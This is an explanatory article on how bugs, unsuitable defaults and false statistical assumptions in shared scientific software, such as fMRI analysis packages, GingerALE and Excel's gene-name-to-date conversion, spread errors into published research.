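# Bugs in Shared Scientific Software and How They Spread into Published Results

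## How an error in shared software reaches published papers

Scientists do much of their analysis with programs that other people wrote. A geneticist sorts results in a commercial spreadsheet, a neuroscientist processes brain scans with a free package from another university, and a chemist runs a script that a colleague attached to a paper. Shared software is any program, script, library or spreadsheet that many research groups use but did not write. A fault is anything that makes the software's output wrong for its stated purpose. One fault can put wrong numbers into hundreds of papers whose authors made no mistake of their own. There are documented cases in brain imaging, genetics, air-pollution research, chemistry and gravitational-wave astronomy. Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities now depend on similar shared toolkits.

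### From a release to a review article

In an invented example, a laboratory releases a program that estimates how much a gene's activity differs between sick and healthy tissue. One line divides by the wrong number, so every difference comes out a fifth too large. The program doesn't crash, and its output looks the way everybody expects. Other groups download it, use it on their own data and publish the results. A few years later, someone reviewing the field pools the results of thirty of these papers into a single estimate. Pooling reduces random errors, which partly cancel, but the bug skews all thirty results in the same direction. The pooled figure is still a fifth too large, and its margin of error is narrower than a single paper's. The researchers who run the next study start from that figure and may never have heard of the program.

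A developer may later notice the faulty line and correct it in the next version. If the developer does not tell users that earlier results may be wrong, the repair is a silent fix, and the published papers stay uncorrected.

Peer review is unlikely to catch these errors. Referees see a manuscript that names the program and perhaps its version, but they rarely see the code. A referee who reran the analysis with the same program would get the same wrong number. Authors seldom check the software either. Lucas Joppa, an ecologist at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues surveyed more than 400 people who model how species interact with their environment, and published the results in *Science* in 2013. Only 8 per cent said that a primary reason for choosing their software was that they had validated it against other methods themselves. Nearly 30 per cent relied on validation in peer-reviewed publications,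 and among users of "click and run" packages the share was 57 per cent. Joppa points out that this reliance is misplaced, because journals rarely review code.

Wide use of a program is no substitute for reading its code. David Soergel (2015) distinguishes between the two in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*. Shellshock, a security flaw in a command-line program on a large share of the world's computers, went unnoticed for 25 years although anyone could have read the source code.

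Some faults are visible only in the code. *Errors due to research software*, a public list that Daniel Katz maintains, includes an entry on a dispute among researchers over supercooled water. The story circulated as one of a "hidden coding error", but the contributor who annotated the entry saw the problem as an unjustified assumption recorded only in the program.

### The Chang retractions

The best-known case in which a software error led to the retraction of a series of papers involves a private program, but it has most of the features of cases involving shared software. Between 2001 and 2005 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transporter proteins of a kind that contributes to drug resistance. In 2006 the group began to retract all five. By then other papers had cited them 729 times, according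 to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

The group had used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays into a crystal of the protein, compute a map of its electron density from the scattered beams, and fit a model of the protein chain into the map. Certain pairs of measurements differ slightly, and the sign of that difference helps to distinguish the true map from its mirror image. An in-house data-conversion program had swapped the two measurements in each pair, reversing the sign. Chang had inherited the program from another laboratory and told Gawrylewski that he "didn't question it then".

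Referees could hardly have found the swap. The methods section of the 2001 paper named only standard packages, as a crystallographer who signed as Dima pointed out on a mailing list. Dima also asked whether other laboratories had used the same flawed program. The error surfaced in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein and it did not match the 2001 structure. Before then, several scientists had been unable to publish results that contradicted the wrong structures, and at least one had a grant application rejected for the same reason, according to Petsko (2007) in *And the second shall be first*.

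Brian Matthews, also a crystallographer, doubted that the program explained so much. In a 2007 comment quoted in Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud*, he accepted that swapped pairs can sometimes produce a mirror-image map, but wrote that "obtaining such a map should immediately signal that an error had occurred". He added that the first MsbA model had fitted the data extraordinarily badly and that the group had discounted the poor fit.

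Two years later Philip Jeffrey tested the explanation. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009), he describes taking data from two other proteins, reversing the sign on purpose and running the usual analysis. The quality statistics were almost identical with and without the reversal, and the resulting maps were mirror images of each other. In sharp data the mistake would have been hard to miss, because the spirals in the protein turn the wrong way, but at the coarse resolution of the first MsbA study their direction was very difficult to see. The reversed sign could therefore produce a plausible map, though it could not have carried the error through five papers by itself. Chang's group had also joined the segments of the chain in the wrong order, refined sixteen copies of the first model at once, which made the fit look better than it was, and left out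 weak data. Jeffrey concluded that the group should have caught the error when it interpreted the maps, which was much of what Matthews had said. Nobody can settle the rest by inspecting the program, because its source code was never made public.

Jeffrey advised using widely deployed and well-tested program suites. This is sensible for a single laboratory, but it also means that a fault in such a suite reaches everyone who followed the advice.

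### Kinds of fault

Faults differ in what somebody would have to examine in order to find them.

- A coding error makes the program do something its author did not intend. In a spreadsheet on public debt and growth, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, and so dropped five countries.
- An unsuitable default is a poor choice that the program makes for the user; the default is the value it uses for a setting when the user chooses none. The authors of a study of autism and brain structure retracted it after finding a problem of this sort: their classification function returned the probability of the correct class if they supplied labels, and otherwise the probability of a "default" class.
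- A false statistical assumption sits in code that works exactly as intended, on data that do not behave as the method requires. Programs for finding clusters of activity in fMRI brain scans assumed a pattern of noise that real scans do not follow.
- A mismatch between two programs arises where each is sound alone. Researchers comparing an ancient Ethiopian genome with modern ones used two incompatible packages, and the combination discarded some of the genetic variants that the man shared with Europeans.
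- An error in copied example code travels by copy and paste, without anyone installing a faulty program. Ragsdale, Nelson and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Bugs in Models of Human History*, describe two errors in models written for msprime, a simulator of population genetics, that reached the published record.

The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp. For example, the spreadsheet feature that turns gene names into dates is a default that suits accountants but not geneticists. But the differences affect how errors can be found. A careful programmer can find a coding error by reading the code, but could read every line of a program that relies on a false statistical assumption without finding anything to fix.

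### Null hypotheses, p-values and likelihoods

Several of the cases involve a few statistical terms, which a coin-toss example can explain. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing unusual is going on, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in about 2.8 per cent of sets of 100 tosses, so the p-value for "too many heads" is about 0.028. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair. By convention, many fields call a result "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

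The false-positive rate is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. If researchers use the 0.05 threshold and the software is right, this rate will be about 5 per cent. If the software computes p-values that are too small, the true rate may be 20 or 50 per cent while the printed threshold is still 0.05. Researchers can measure the true rate by running the program many times on null data, which are known to contain no effect, and counting the false positives.

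Likelihood measures how probable each candidate explanation makes the observed data. The probability of getting exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 1.1 per cent for a fair coin and about 8.1 per cent for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. That result therefore favours the biased coin by a factor of about 7.5. To estimate a quantity such as the mass of a star, researchers compare likelihoods across all its possible values. An error in the likelihood formula can shift the estimate however good the data are.

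A larger sample gives little protection against software errors. Soergel notes that a study's computations usually come after data collection, so an error in them can be independent of sample size and of how often the researchers repeated the earlier steps.

### Affected papers and changed results

An affected paper is one whose analysis ran the faulty code, whether or not its results changed. A changed result is a published number or conclusion that differs once the fault is removed. The number of affected papers can be very different from the number of changed results.

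In 2007, Barry Hall asked *PLoS Computational Biology* to retract a paper on evolutionary trees, of which he was the senior author. A software bug had made its conclusion "completely wrong", he told Flores in *PLoS journal retracts phylogenetics paper*. In the Ethiopian genome case, Pontus Skoglund and David Reich repeated the comparison and could not find the Eurasian ancestry that the original team had reported in West and Central Africa. They told the team, which then discovered the processing error. According to Scientific American's *Error Found in Study of First Ancient African Genome* (2016), the error invalidated that claim but not the migration into East Africa or the genome itself. In the case behind *Notes on fiber length measurements*, one wrong assumption in a neuroscience tool substantially changed another group's measurements but not its main conclusions.

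BLOSUM62 is a table of scores that programs use to align protein sequences and find related ones. It is used throughout biology, but according to Soergel, nobody noticed errors in it for 15 years. In 2008, Mark Styczynski and colleagues found that the miscalculated table performed better in searches than the correct one. The errors affected an enormous number of papers and may have improved the results of many of them.

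Anyone can estimate the number of affected papers by searching for citations of the program, although this misses users who never named it and includes some who never ran the faulty part. Counting changed results requires getting each paper's data and settings and running the analysis again, which nobody has done for most affected papers. A headline about hundreds of affected studies is therefore weak evidence of how many are wrong, and a list of known changed results may be short only because few people looked.

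### Soergel's estimate

How often should one expect a fault to matter? Soergel offered a formula for the number of errors that affect the result of a single run of a program:

errors per run = lines of code × share of lines executed × errors per line × chance that an error meaningfully changes the result × chance that the wrong result looks plausible

He included the last factor because a scientist who gets an absurd answer usually looks for the cause. For the error rate, he started from an industry estimate of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code and judged that even very careful teams rarely do better than 1 per 1,000. He then worked through two examples.

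| | Medium-scale bioinformatics analysis | Small, rigorously tested analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share executed | 20% | 100% |
| Errors per 1,000 lines | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of changing the result | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of looking plausible | 10% | 50% |
| Expected errors per run | 2 | 0.05 |

In the first example, the program executes 20,000 lines containing 200 errors. Of these, 20 change the result, and 2 of those 20 make it wrong but still plausible. Soergel put the probability of a wrong output at "effectively 100%", which is slightly too high. If errors occur independently, an average of two per run gives about an 86 per cent chance of at least one. In the second example the chance is about 5 per cent, as he says. The plausibility factor is higher there because testing has already removed the bugs that gave obviously wrong answers.

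Soergel called his inputs "educated guesses" and "rank speculation". The expected number of errors is proportional to each of them. If only 1 error in 100 changes the output, instead of 1 in 10, the first example falls from 2 expected errors to 0.2, and the chance of a wrong output falls to about 18 per cent. One can measure or estimate the first three factors for a given program, but the last two are usually unknown, so the formula is best used as a list of what one would need to know. After reviewers of the 2014 version objected to its wording, Soergel softened his claims, added "may" to the title and stated that he had no empirical evidence of how often results are invalid because of software errors.

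It also describes one run by one group, and when groups share software, their errors tend to occur together. Suppose a hundred laboratories each write their own small program with the 5 per cent risk of the second example. About five will publish wrong results, probably wrong in different ways, and the other ninety-five will disagree with them. If all hundred instead use one program with the same risk, and use it in the same way, the expected number of wrong papers is still five. But there is a 95 per cent chance that none are wrong, and a 5 per cent chance that all hundred are wrong and appear to confirm one another.

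## Brain imaging: false positives in fMRI cluster analysis

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells. Researchers scan volunteers during a task, such as judging whether two words rhyme, and look for places in the brain where the signal rises and falls with the task. Most of them analyse the scans with one of three programs: SPM (Statistical Parametric Mapping), FSL (the FMRIB Software Library) or AFNI (Analysis of Functional NeuroImages). In 2016 three researchers published a test of these programs on scans of people who were doing no task. One common procedure should have falsely found activity in 5 per cent of the analyses, but with some settings it typically did so in 15 to 40 per cent. A false statistical assumption that all three programs shared caused more of these false positives than the software bug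 that headlines blamed.

### From voxels to clusters

A scan divides the brain into voxels, which are small boxes a few millimetres across. A typical group analysis has four steps.

1. For each volunteer, the program blurs the images slightly to reduce noise and estimates how strongly each voxel's signal follows the task.
2. It lines up all the brains on a common template and runs a statistical test at every voxel. A one-sample test asks whether the average response of one group differs from zero, and a two-sample test asks whether two groups differ from each other.
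3. It keeps the voxels whose p-values fall below a first threshold, often 0.01 or 0.001, and joins neighbouring survivors into clusters.
4. It calculates how large a cluster has to be before chance would produce one that size, anywhere in the brain, in only 5 per cent of analyses. It reports the clusters above that size as significant.

The last two steps are there because each analysis runs so many tests. At a resolution of three millimetres, the brain has roughly 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, and many studies test more. With 100,000 voxels, a threshold of 0.001 alone would produce up to 100 false positives, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Researchers therefore try to control the familywise error rate, the probability that an analysis reports at least one false positive anywhere in the brain. If this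 rate is 5 per cent, 95 out of 100 analyses of pure noise will report nothing.

One way to control it is to test each voxel separately against a very strict threshold, such as 0.05 divided by 100,000 tests, or 0.0000005. This voxelwise approach misses a lot of real activity, partly because it treats neighbouring voxels as independent when they share blood supply and noise. The clusterwise approach in steps 3 and 4 is more sensitive. Many neighbouring voxels seldom pass the first threshold together by chance, so a large cluster can be good evidence even if no single voxel in it is good evidence on its own.

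How often chance produces a cluster of a given size depends on the noise. If the noise comes in broad patches, chance clusters will be large, and the size limit must be higher. SPM and FSL calculate the limit with formulas from random field theory, a branch of mathematics that describes smooth random images. AFNI calculates it by simulating noise with a tool called 3dClustSim. Both methods are parametric, meaning that they assume a particular form for the noise.

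A permutation test gets the limit from the data instead. To compare two groups, the program shuffles the group labels thousands of times, records the size of the largest cluster each time, and sets the limit at the size that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed. For a single group, it randomly flips the signs of the volunteers' responses. David Mehler, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, noted in *Journal Club on "Cluster Failure"* that the main practical drawback is computing time.

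### Three million analyses of resting brains

Developers had mostly checked these methods on simulated noise, because real scans are expensive. Public data archives removed that obstacle. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson used scans of 499 people at rest: 198 from Beijing, 198 from Cambridge and 103 from Oulu in Finland. They invented task timings, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had followed them. Because the volunteers had done no task, any activity that matched the timings was a false positive. For two-sample tests, they drew both groups at random from the same pool of healthy people. Testers can run a null test like this without knowing a program's code, and it would work equally well on tools for testing AI systems.

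They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random groups for each combination of program, blurring, timing, group size and threshold, about 3 million analyses in all. The false-positive rate for a combination was the share of its 1,000 analyses that reported any significant result. With 1,000 analyses, a test with a true rate of 5 per cent should have a measured rate between about 3.7 and 6.4 per cent.

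| Method | First threshold | Observed familywise error rate (nominal rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voxelwise, parametric | none | about 5% or lower |
| Clusterwise, parametric | 0.01 | mostly 15–40%, highest 70% |
| Clusterwise, parametric | 0.001 | mostly 5–15% |
| Permutation, two-sample | 0.01 or 0.001 | about 5% |
| Permutation, one-sample | 0.01 or 0.001 | about 5% in many cases, highest 40% |

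The "mostly" ranges come from the AFNI team's later summary of the published results. They exclude FLAME1, an option in FSL whose false-positive rate often stayed below 5 per cent.

The 70 per cent rate occurred with one combination of settings: Oulu scans, a one-sample test on 40 people, a first threshold of 0.01, and FSL's ordinary method with 4 mm of blurring. It is the share of those analyses that contained at least one false cluster, not the share of reported clusters that are false, as the blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out within weeks in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*. A study that finds nineteen real clusters and one false one counts as a familywise error, but only 5 per cent of its clusters are false.

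Many researchers used a first threshold of 0.001 and then accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels, without calculating a size limit. In an earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson found that this rule produced false positives in 50 to 90 per cent of analyses with every tool except FLAME1.

They also reanalysed four public datasets from real tasks, running both FSL's parametric method and its permutation test on each. One cluster in a study of word and object processing had a p-value of 0.018 by the parametric method and 0.249 by permutation, so a researcher would have published it using the first method but not the second. With a first threshold of 0.01, the permutation p-value for a cluster of 400 voxels was roughly 10 to 100 times the parametric one.

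### The shared assumption

All three programs assumed that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls with the distance *r* between them along a Gaussian curve:

f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

The value *b* sets the width of the curve. If *b* is 5 mm, the correlation is 0.61 for voxels 5 mm apart and only 0.0003 for voxels 20 mm apart. In real scans it falls quickly at first, but then tails off much more slowly. The team that maintains AFNI, at the US National Institute of Mental Health, found a formula that fits better. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, mixed the Gaussian with an exponential curve:

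h(r) = a × exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r / c)

With the illustrative values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 5 mm and *c* = 10 mm, the correlation at 5 mm is still 0.61, but at 20 mm it is about 0.07, roughly 200 times the Gaussian figure. Distant voxels therefore cross the first threshold together more often, and chance clusters grow larger, than the Gaussian model predicts.

The long tail also explains much of the difference between the two thresholds. Many voxels pass a threshold of 0.01, and they form clusters wide enough for the tail to matter. At 0.001 the clusters are small, and the Gaussian curve is nearly right over short distances.

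The programs also assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. It is smoother in some regions than in others, and false clusters were more common in the smoother regions. They appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, near the back of the brain's midline.

The program's default therefore had a large effect on a study's error rate. SPM's default first threshold was 0.001, FSL's was 0.01, and AFNI had no default. Eklund and his co-authors cite a survey of published studies in which about 70 per cent of SPM users and 65 per cent of FSL users had used their program's default. Two laboratories could make the same false assumption about the same kind of data and get very different error rates because each had kept its program's default threshold.

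### The error in 3dClustSim

The coding error affected only AFNI. Its 3dClustSim program fills a three-dimensional grid with random noise, smooths it to resemble real scans, rescales it to a variance of 1, applies the first threshold and records the clusters that remain. After many repetitions, it tabulates how often clusters of each size arise by chance.

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. At the edge of the grid, some of those values lay outside, and the program in effect counted them as zeros, so the simulated noise was too weak near the edge. The program therefore underestimated the overall variance and scaled the noise up too far, which tends to make chance clusters larger. But clusters also hardly ever formed near the edge, as if the brain were smaller than it is. On balance, the size limit came out too low. In one example, the corrected program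 gave a limit 15 per cent higher.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al.*, quote figures from their original paper on how fixing the bug changed AFNI's false positive rate. In one example, with a first threshold of 0.01, the rate fell from 31.0 to 27.1 per cent. With a threshold of 0.001, it fell from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent. The bug accounted for about 15 per cent of the excess over the nominal 5 per cent rate in the first case and about 45 per cent in the second. In their own simulations, Cox and colleagues found that the bug added at most 3 to 5 percentage points at 0.01, and 1 to 2 at 0.001.

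The error had been in the program for 15 years. Eklund and his co-authors noticed that AFNI's false positive rates were higher than the other packages' in some settings, and they examined how 3dClustSim worked to find out why. They wrote that they could never have identified the bug if AFNI had not been open source. That is an advantage over the private program in the Chang case. But AFNI's code had already been open to readers, and the researchers examined the right part of it only after seeing an odd result on null data.

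The AFNI team repaired the program in May 2015, after an email from Eklund and his co-authors, and listed the repair as "MINOR" in the public change log. The team described the new treatment of edges and credited Eklund and Nichols, but did not mention that earlier size limits had been too low, so on this evidence it was a silent fix. The label "minor" is easier to defend than that omission, if it describes the bug's size. Some users learned what the bug meant for earlier results from the 2015 manuscript, but most learned it from the news the following summer.

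### The claim about 40,000 studies

*Cluster failure* states in its summary for general readers that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". *Wired* ran the headline "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question", and other outlets published similar ones. These stories linked the number of all fMRI papers to a bug in one program that changed error rates by a few percentage points.

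Nichols soon withdrew the number, writing "There is one number I regret: 40,000" in a blog post reproduced in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). The 40,000 was an estimate of the size of the whole fMRI literature, including papers that did not use the methods in question. He replaced it with a calculation based on earlier surveys of fMRI papers.

| Papers remaining after each step | Share kept | Number |
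|---|---|---|
| "fMRI" or "functional MRI" in title or abstract | | 40,000 |
| Contain original data | 80% | 32,000 |
| Correct for multiple tests | 59% | 18,880 |
| Use clusterwise tests | 79% | about 14,900 |
| Use a first threshold of 0.01 or looser | 24% | about 3,600 |

Nichols rounded the last two figures to 15,000 and 3,500. He called the samples behind them "perhaps fragile". One survey covered 300 papers, and another gave usable thresholds for 480. In the second survey, the problem was spread unevenly across software packages. Of the 68 studies that used FSL, 53 had a first threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM.

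He had expected a higher total. It was low partly because about 13,000 papers with original data had not corrected for multiple tests at all, so they could not have used a faulty correction. Most of those papers probably have less reliable results than the 3,500.

The authors also asked *PNAS* to correct the paper. The journal first declined on the grounds that the change corrected an interpretation, not a fact, but it had agreed by 19 July 2016. The new sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results.

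Both of Nichols's estimates are of the number of affected papers, not the number of changed results. Most fMRI researchers had not shared the data or full statistical maps needed to check which results would change. Nichols expected strong effects to survive and thought weak ones might be noise.

### What the critics disputed

The AFNI team objected most to the emphasis on 70 per cent. That figure was the worst result from more than 3,000 sets of simulations, and it did not come from AFNI. Cox and colleagues noted that, by the same standard, the permutation method Eklund's group preferred gave "up to 40%" false positives. They called the paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" in a letter to *PNAS*, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017). Eklund and his co-authors conceded that quoting the highest rate had led to "a too pessimistic view", and that the bug's effect was minor.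 They still held that AFNI had done worse than SPM and FSL in some settings. For one set of two-sample tests on the Beijing scans, AFNI's false positive rates were 23 to 31 per cent, compared with 13 to 20 for SPM and 14 to 18 for FSL.

The AFNI team was right about the headline number, but typical false-positive rates of 15 to 40 per cent are still three to eight times the 5 per cent that users expected. The team did not dispute the main diagnosis. It adopted the long-tailed noise model, which reduced the rates but left many of them above 5 per cent, and added a permutation method that brought them close to 5 per cent.

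Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who develop SPM, argued in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the finding was not new. They wrote that clusterwise tests fail only when the first threshold is too lenient, and that the theory had always implied this. The approximations behind the formulas hold only at high thresholds. This argument defends the theory better than the software, because FSL's default was the lenient threshold and thousands of papers had used it. Even the stricter threshold of 0.001 was not entirely safe, since Nichols reported that its error rates were almost always somewhat above 5 per cent.

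Other critics thought the familywise error rate was the wrong measure. Daniel Kessler, Mike Angstadt and Chandra Sripada instead used the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Their letter appeared in *PNAS* beside a commentary by Brown and Behrmann, *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*. Using real task data, they checked whether clusters that had passed the old tests also passed a permutation-based limit on false discoveries. Nearly all clusters found with a first threshold of 0.001 did. With a first threshold of 0.01, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 passed consistently. Eklund and his co-authors welcomed this as a guide to old papers, but warned that the cutoff probably depends on the program, the scanner settings, the blurring and the number of volunteers.

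Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, pointed to a setting that the original study had not varied, the voxel size to which programs resample the scans when they align the brains. The results of parametric tests depend heavily on that size. Each error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of settings, not to SPM or FSL in general.

### Were the resting scans really null data?

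Scott Slotnick, a cognitive neuroscientist, challenged the test itself, arguing that the brain stays active at rest, so some of the supposed false positives could be real activity. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson responded in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017).

The objection is weak for the two-sample tests. When researchers split healthy people into two groups at random, there is no systematic difference between the groups to find, whatever resting brains do. The parametric methods failed there too. The objection is more serious for one-sample tests, which would detect anything the volunteers' brains had in common at the invented task times. Critics also noted that the original study had given everyone in an analysis the same timings.

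Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols returned to both points in *Cluster failure revisited*, published online in October 2018 and in print in 2019. They created two new designs with two pretend tasks and longer rests, and in one of them every volunteer had a different random schedule. If shared responses to the schedule had caused the false positives, the random schedules should have removed them, but the error rates were no lower.

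They did find a problem with some of the null data. The one-sample permutation test had performed badly on the Oulu scans, and maps of the false clusters suggested that the source was large veins, especially the one that runs along the top of the brain. Signals from these veins happened to match the invented timings in many volunteers. They then used a program that splits a scan into components and removes those that look like noise, and tested for both increases and decreases. Together, these changes brought the permutation test's false positive rate to about 5 per cent for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the program on hand-labelled examples from those scans.

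Veins may account for much of the most widely quoted false-positive rate, the 70 per cent from a one-sample test on the Oulu scans. The permutation test makes no assumption about smoothness, yet it gave 40 per cent in the same group of results. Veins can't explain the wider problem, though, because cleaning the scans did not bring the rate for FSL's ordinary parametric method down to 5 per cent, and signals that every volunteer shares cancel out in a two-sample test.

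The follow-up paper also gives a new estimate that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI publications had used parametric tests with the 0.01 threshold. According to the authors, an effect reported in one of these publications may be real and survive better methods, may be real but lose its significance, or may never have existed. A fourth possibility is a false positive that later studies happen to confirm in other populations. Usually nobody can tell which applies. The authors recommend the most scepticism for papers with no correction and for clusters found with the 0.01 threshold whose p-values are only just below 0.05. Large clusters with much smaller p-values have a better chance of surviving.

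### Whether practice changed

The programs changed quickly. By early 2017, researchers could run permutation tests with all three, though SPM users needed an add-on. The February 2017 teaching slides *Cluster-izing in AFNI* (Cox, 2017) advised users to either combine the new noise model with a first threshold of 0.002 or stricter, or use the permutation option.

Published papers also became more likely to report a formal correction for multiple tests, although it is hard to say how much of this was due to *Cluster failure*. An earlier survey had found that 41 per cent of 241 papers from 2007 to 2012 reported no such correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 95.6 per cent of 388 papers published in 2017 did report one. About 70 per cent of the 388 used clusterwise tests for their main results, so researchers had not abandoned the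 method. Some of the improvement must have come before the controversy, since the two sets of papers are years apart and many of those from 2017 would have been under way by mid-2016.

*Exercise challenge alters Default Mode Network dynamics in Gulf War Illness*, published in 2019, may be an example of a partial update. It names the AFNI version used, explains that this version included changes made in response to Eklund's work, and uses the 0.001 threshold. But it describes the smoothness of the images with a single width, as in the old Gaussian model, and not with the three values of the new one. The analysis may have included the bug fix without the more important correction, which users had to switch on with a separate option.

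Other developers now use the null test to check new methods. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) proposed a new method for judging clusters and measured its false-positive rate on the Oulu scans that Eklund and his co-authors had prepared. The rate stayed within the expected range.

### GingerALE

Researchers often pool results from fMRI papers by collecting the brain locations that each paper reports as active and looking for where they coincide. GingerALE, a popular program for this, turns each reported location into a small cloud of probability, combines the clouds from all the papers, and tests whether they overlap more than randomly scattered locations would. Like the analysis of a single study, this method tests every voxel, so it needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

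GingerALE's statistical correction contained errors that let too many false positives through. Its developers fixed them in version 2.3.6 and described them in a technical report published online in 2016 and in print in 2017. At least one research group then corrected its own paper. In *Corrigendum*, Keuken, Müller-Axt and colleagues (2017) reported that their meta-analysis of decision-making had used a version with "several severe implementation errors", and that its threshold had been more lenient than they had stated. Simon Eickhoff, first author on the technical report, also co-wrote that meta-analysis.

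An earlier warning sign came in 2013, when *Coordinate Based Meta-Analysis of Functional Neuroimaging Data* described a test of GingerALE on randomly placed locations. The program found a median of three significant clusters per run, while the paper's new method found none in 1,000 runs. It is unclear how many of GingerALE's clusters came from the errors its developers later reported, because a lenient correction method could also have produced some of them.

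The two problems can compound each other. In the resting-scan tests, false clusters appeared repeatedly in the posterior cingulate, whereas false clusters in random places would rarely coincide. Researchers conducting a meta-analysis of many affected papers could mistake that pattern for agreement between independent studies, even with a correct version of GingerALE.

Version 2.3.6 also made cluster-level control of the familywise error rate the default. According to *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database*, this became the most popular method in 2016, replacing one that Eickhoff and colleagues had advised against. The paper attributes the change to their papers and a later reporting guideline as well as the release, so the effect of the new default alone is unknown. Older meta-analyses remain in the literature, and readers can identify the affected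 ones only if the authors reported the software version. *Which software packages did researchers use to meta-analyze fMRI data?*, a survey of papers from 2019 to 2024, therefore recorded versions as well as program names.

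## Genetics: gene names that spreadsheets turn into dates

Unlike the brain-imaging programs, Microsoft Excel is a general-purpose spreadsheet, and one of its defaults has caused trouble for geneticists for more than twenty years. Every human gene has a short official symbol, and some of these symbols used to look like dates. If a researcher types SEPT2 or MARCH1 into a cell, Excel changes it to 2 September or 1 March without warning. In three scans of published papers, between a fifth and a third of the papers that shared gene lists as Excel files contained such errors.

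### What the saved file contains

Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900 and adds an instruction to display that number as a date. If the user gives no year, Excel supplies the current one. These are the results for four real inputs, with the dates converted in 2025:

| Input | Excel displays | Excel stores |
|---|---|---|
| SEPT2 | 2-Sep | 45902 |
| MARCH1 | 1-Mar | 45717 |
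| DEC1 | 1-Dec | 45992 |
| 2310009E13 | 2.31E+19 | 2310009 × 10¹³ |

The last input is a label from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, for a piece of cloned DNA. Its ending, E13, is a position on a laboratory plate, but Excel treats the E as "times ten to the power of". *Mistaken Identifiers* (Zeeberg, Riss, Kane and colleagues, 2004) gives the result as 2.31E+13, and a later paper repeats that figure, but the correct result of the conversion is 2.31E+19.

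Once Excel converts SEPT2 to a date, the cell no longer contains the gene name, and changing its format back to text gives 45902. Zeeberg and colleagues therefore called the conversions irreversible. This is true of the RIKEN labels once someone exports the sheet as plain text, because Excel then writes only the few digits it displays, which could match many different clones.

Gene names that have been converted to dates can sometimes be recovered. In a list of human genes, 2-Sep almost certainly began as SEPT2. But 1-Mar could be either of two different genes, MARCH1 or MARC1, and the repair tool described in *Gene Updater* cannot choose between them unless the file also contains a description or another identifier. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, found 987 files with converted names. Of these, 166 had no accession numbers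 or genome positions from which a reader could work out the original names.

### The 2004 warning and the two large scans

Zeeberg's group met the problem while testing two of its own programs on data from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Some gene names kept coming back as "unknown". The group traced this to Excel and listed 30 gene names that it turned into dates. About 3 per cent of RIKEN labels, more than 2,000 of 60,770, were also vulnerable. The group published work-arounds and a short script for detecting the errors, and asked for the conversions to stop being the default. A copy of the abstract, *Gene name errors introduced by Excel* (2004), went round a bioinformatics mailing list that July.

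Twelve years later, Ziemann and colleagues measured how common the errors were. Their scripts downloaded 35,175 supplementary Excel files from 18 journals, from 2005 to 2015. The scripts treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five known gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and numbers in scientific notation. The researchers opened every suspect file and confirmed errors in 704 of the 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, or 19.6 per cent. In *BMC Bioinformatics*, which had published the 2004 warning, the share was 13.8 per cent.

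Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the scan on a larger scale. They searched 166,139 articles published between 2014 and 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, that had a word beginning with "genom" in the title or abstract. Their script also looked for five-digit numbers such as 45902, which the first scan had missed. After checking the suspect files by hand, they confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists (30.9 per cent).

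The difference between the two scans doesn't show that the problem grew by half. In a sample of 2,160 affected files from the second scan, 15.7 per cent had five-digit errors. Leaving out that share of papers would lower the rate to about 26 per cent, so the better script explains only part of the gap. The choice of journals doesn't fully explain the rest, because the rate also rose within single journals, from 17 to 26 per cent in *PLoS One* and from 31 to 44 per cent in *Nature*. But the first scan went back to 2005, and longer gene lists in later papers would raise the rate even if researchers were no more careless. The yearly figures within the second scan are a better guide to the trend because one method produced them all, and they stayed between 28.1 and 32.9 per cent.

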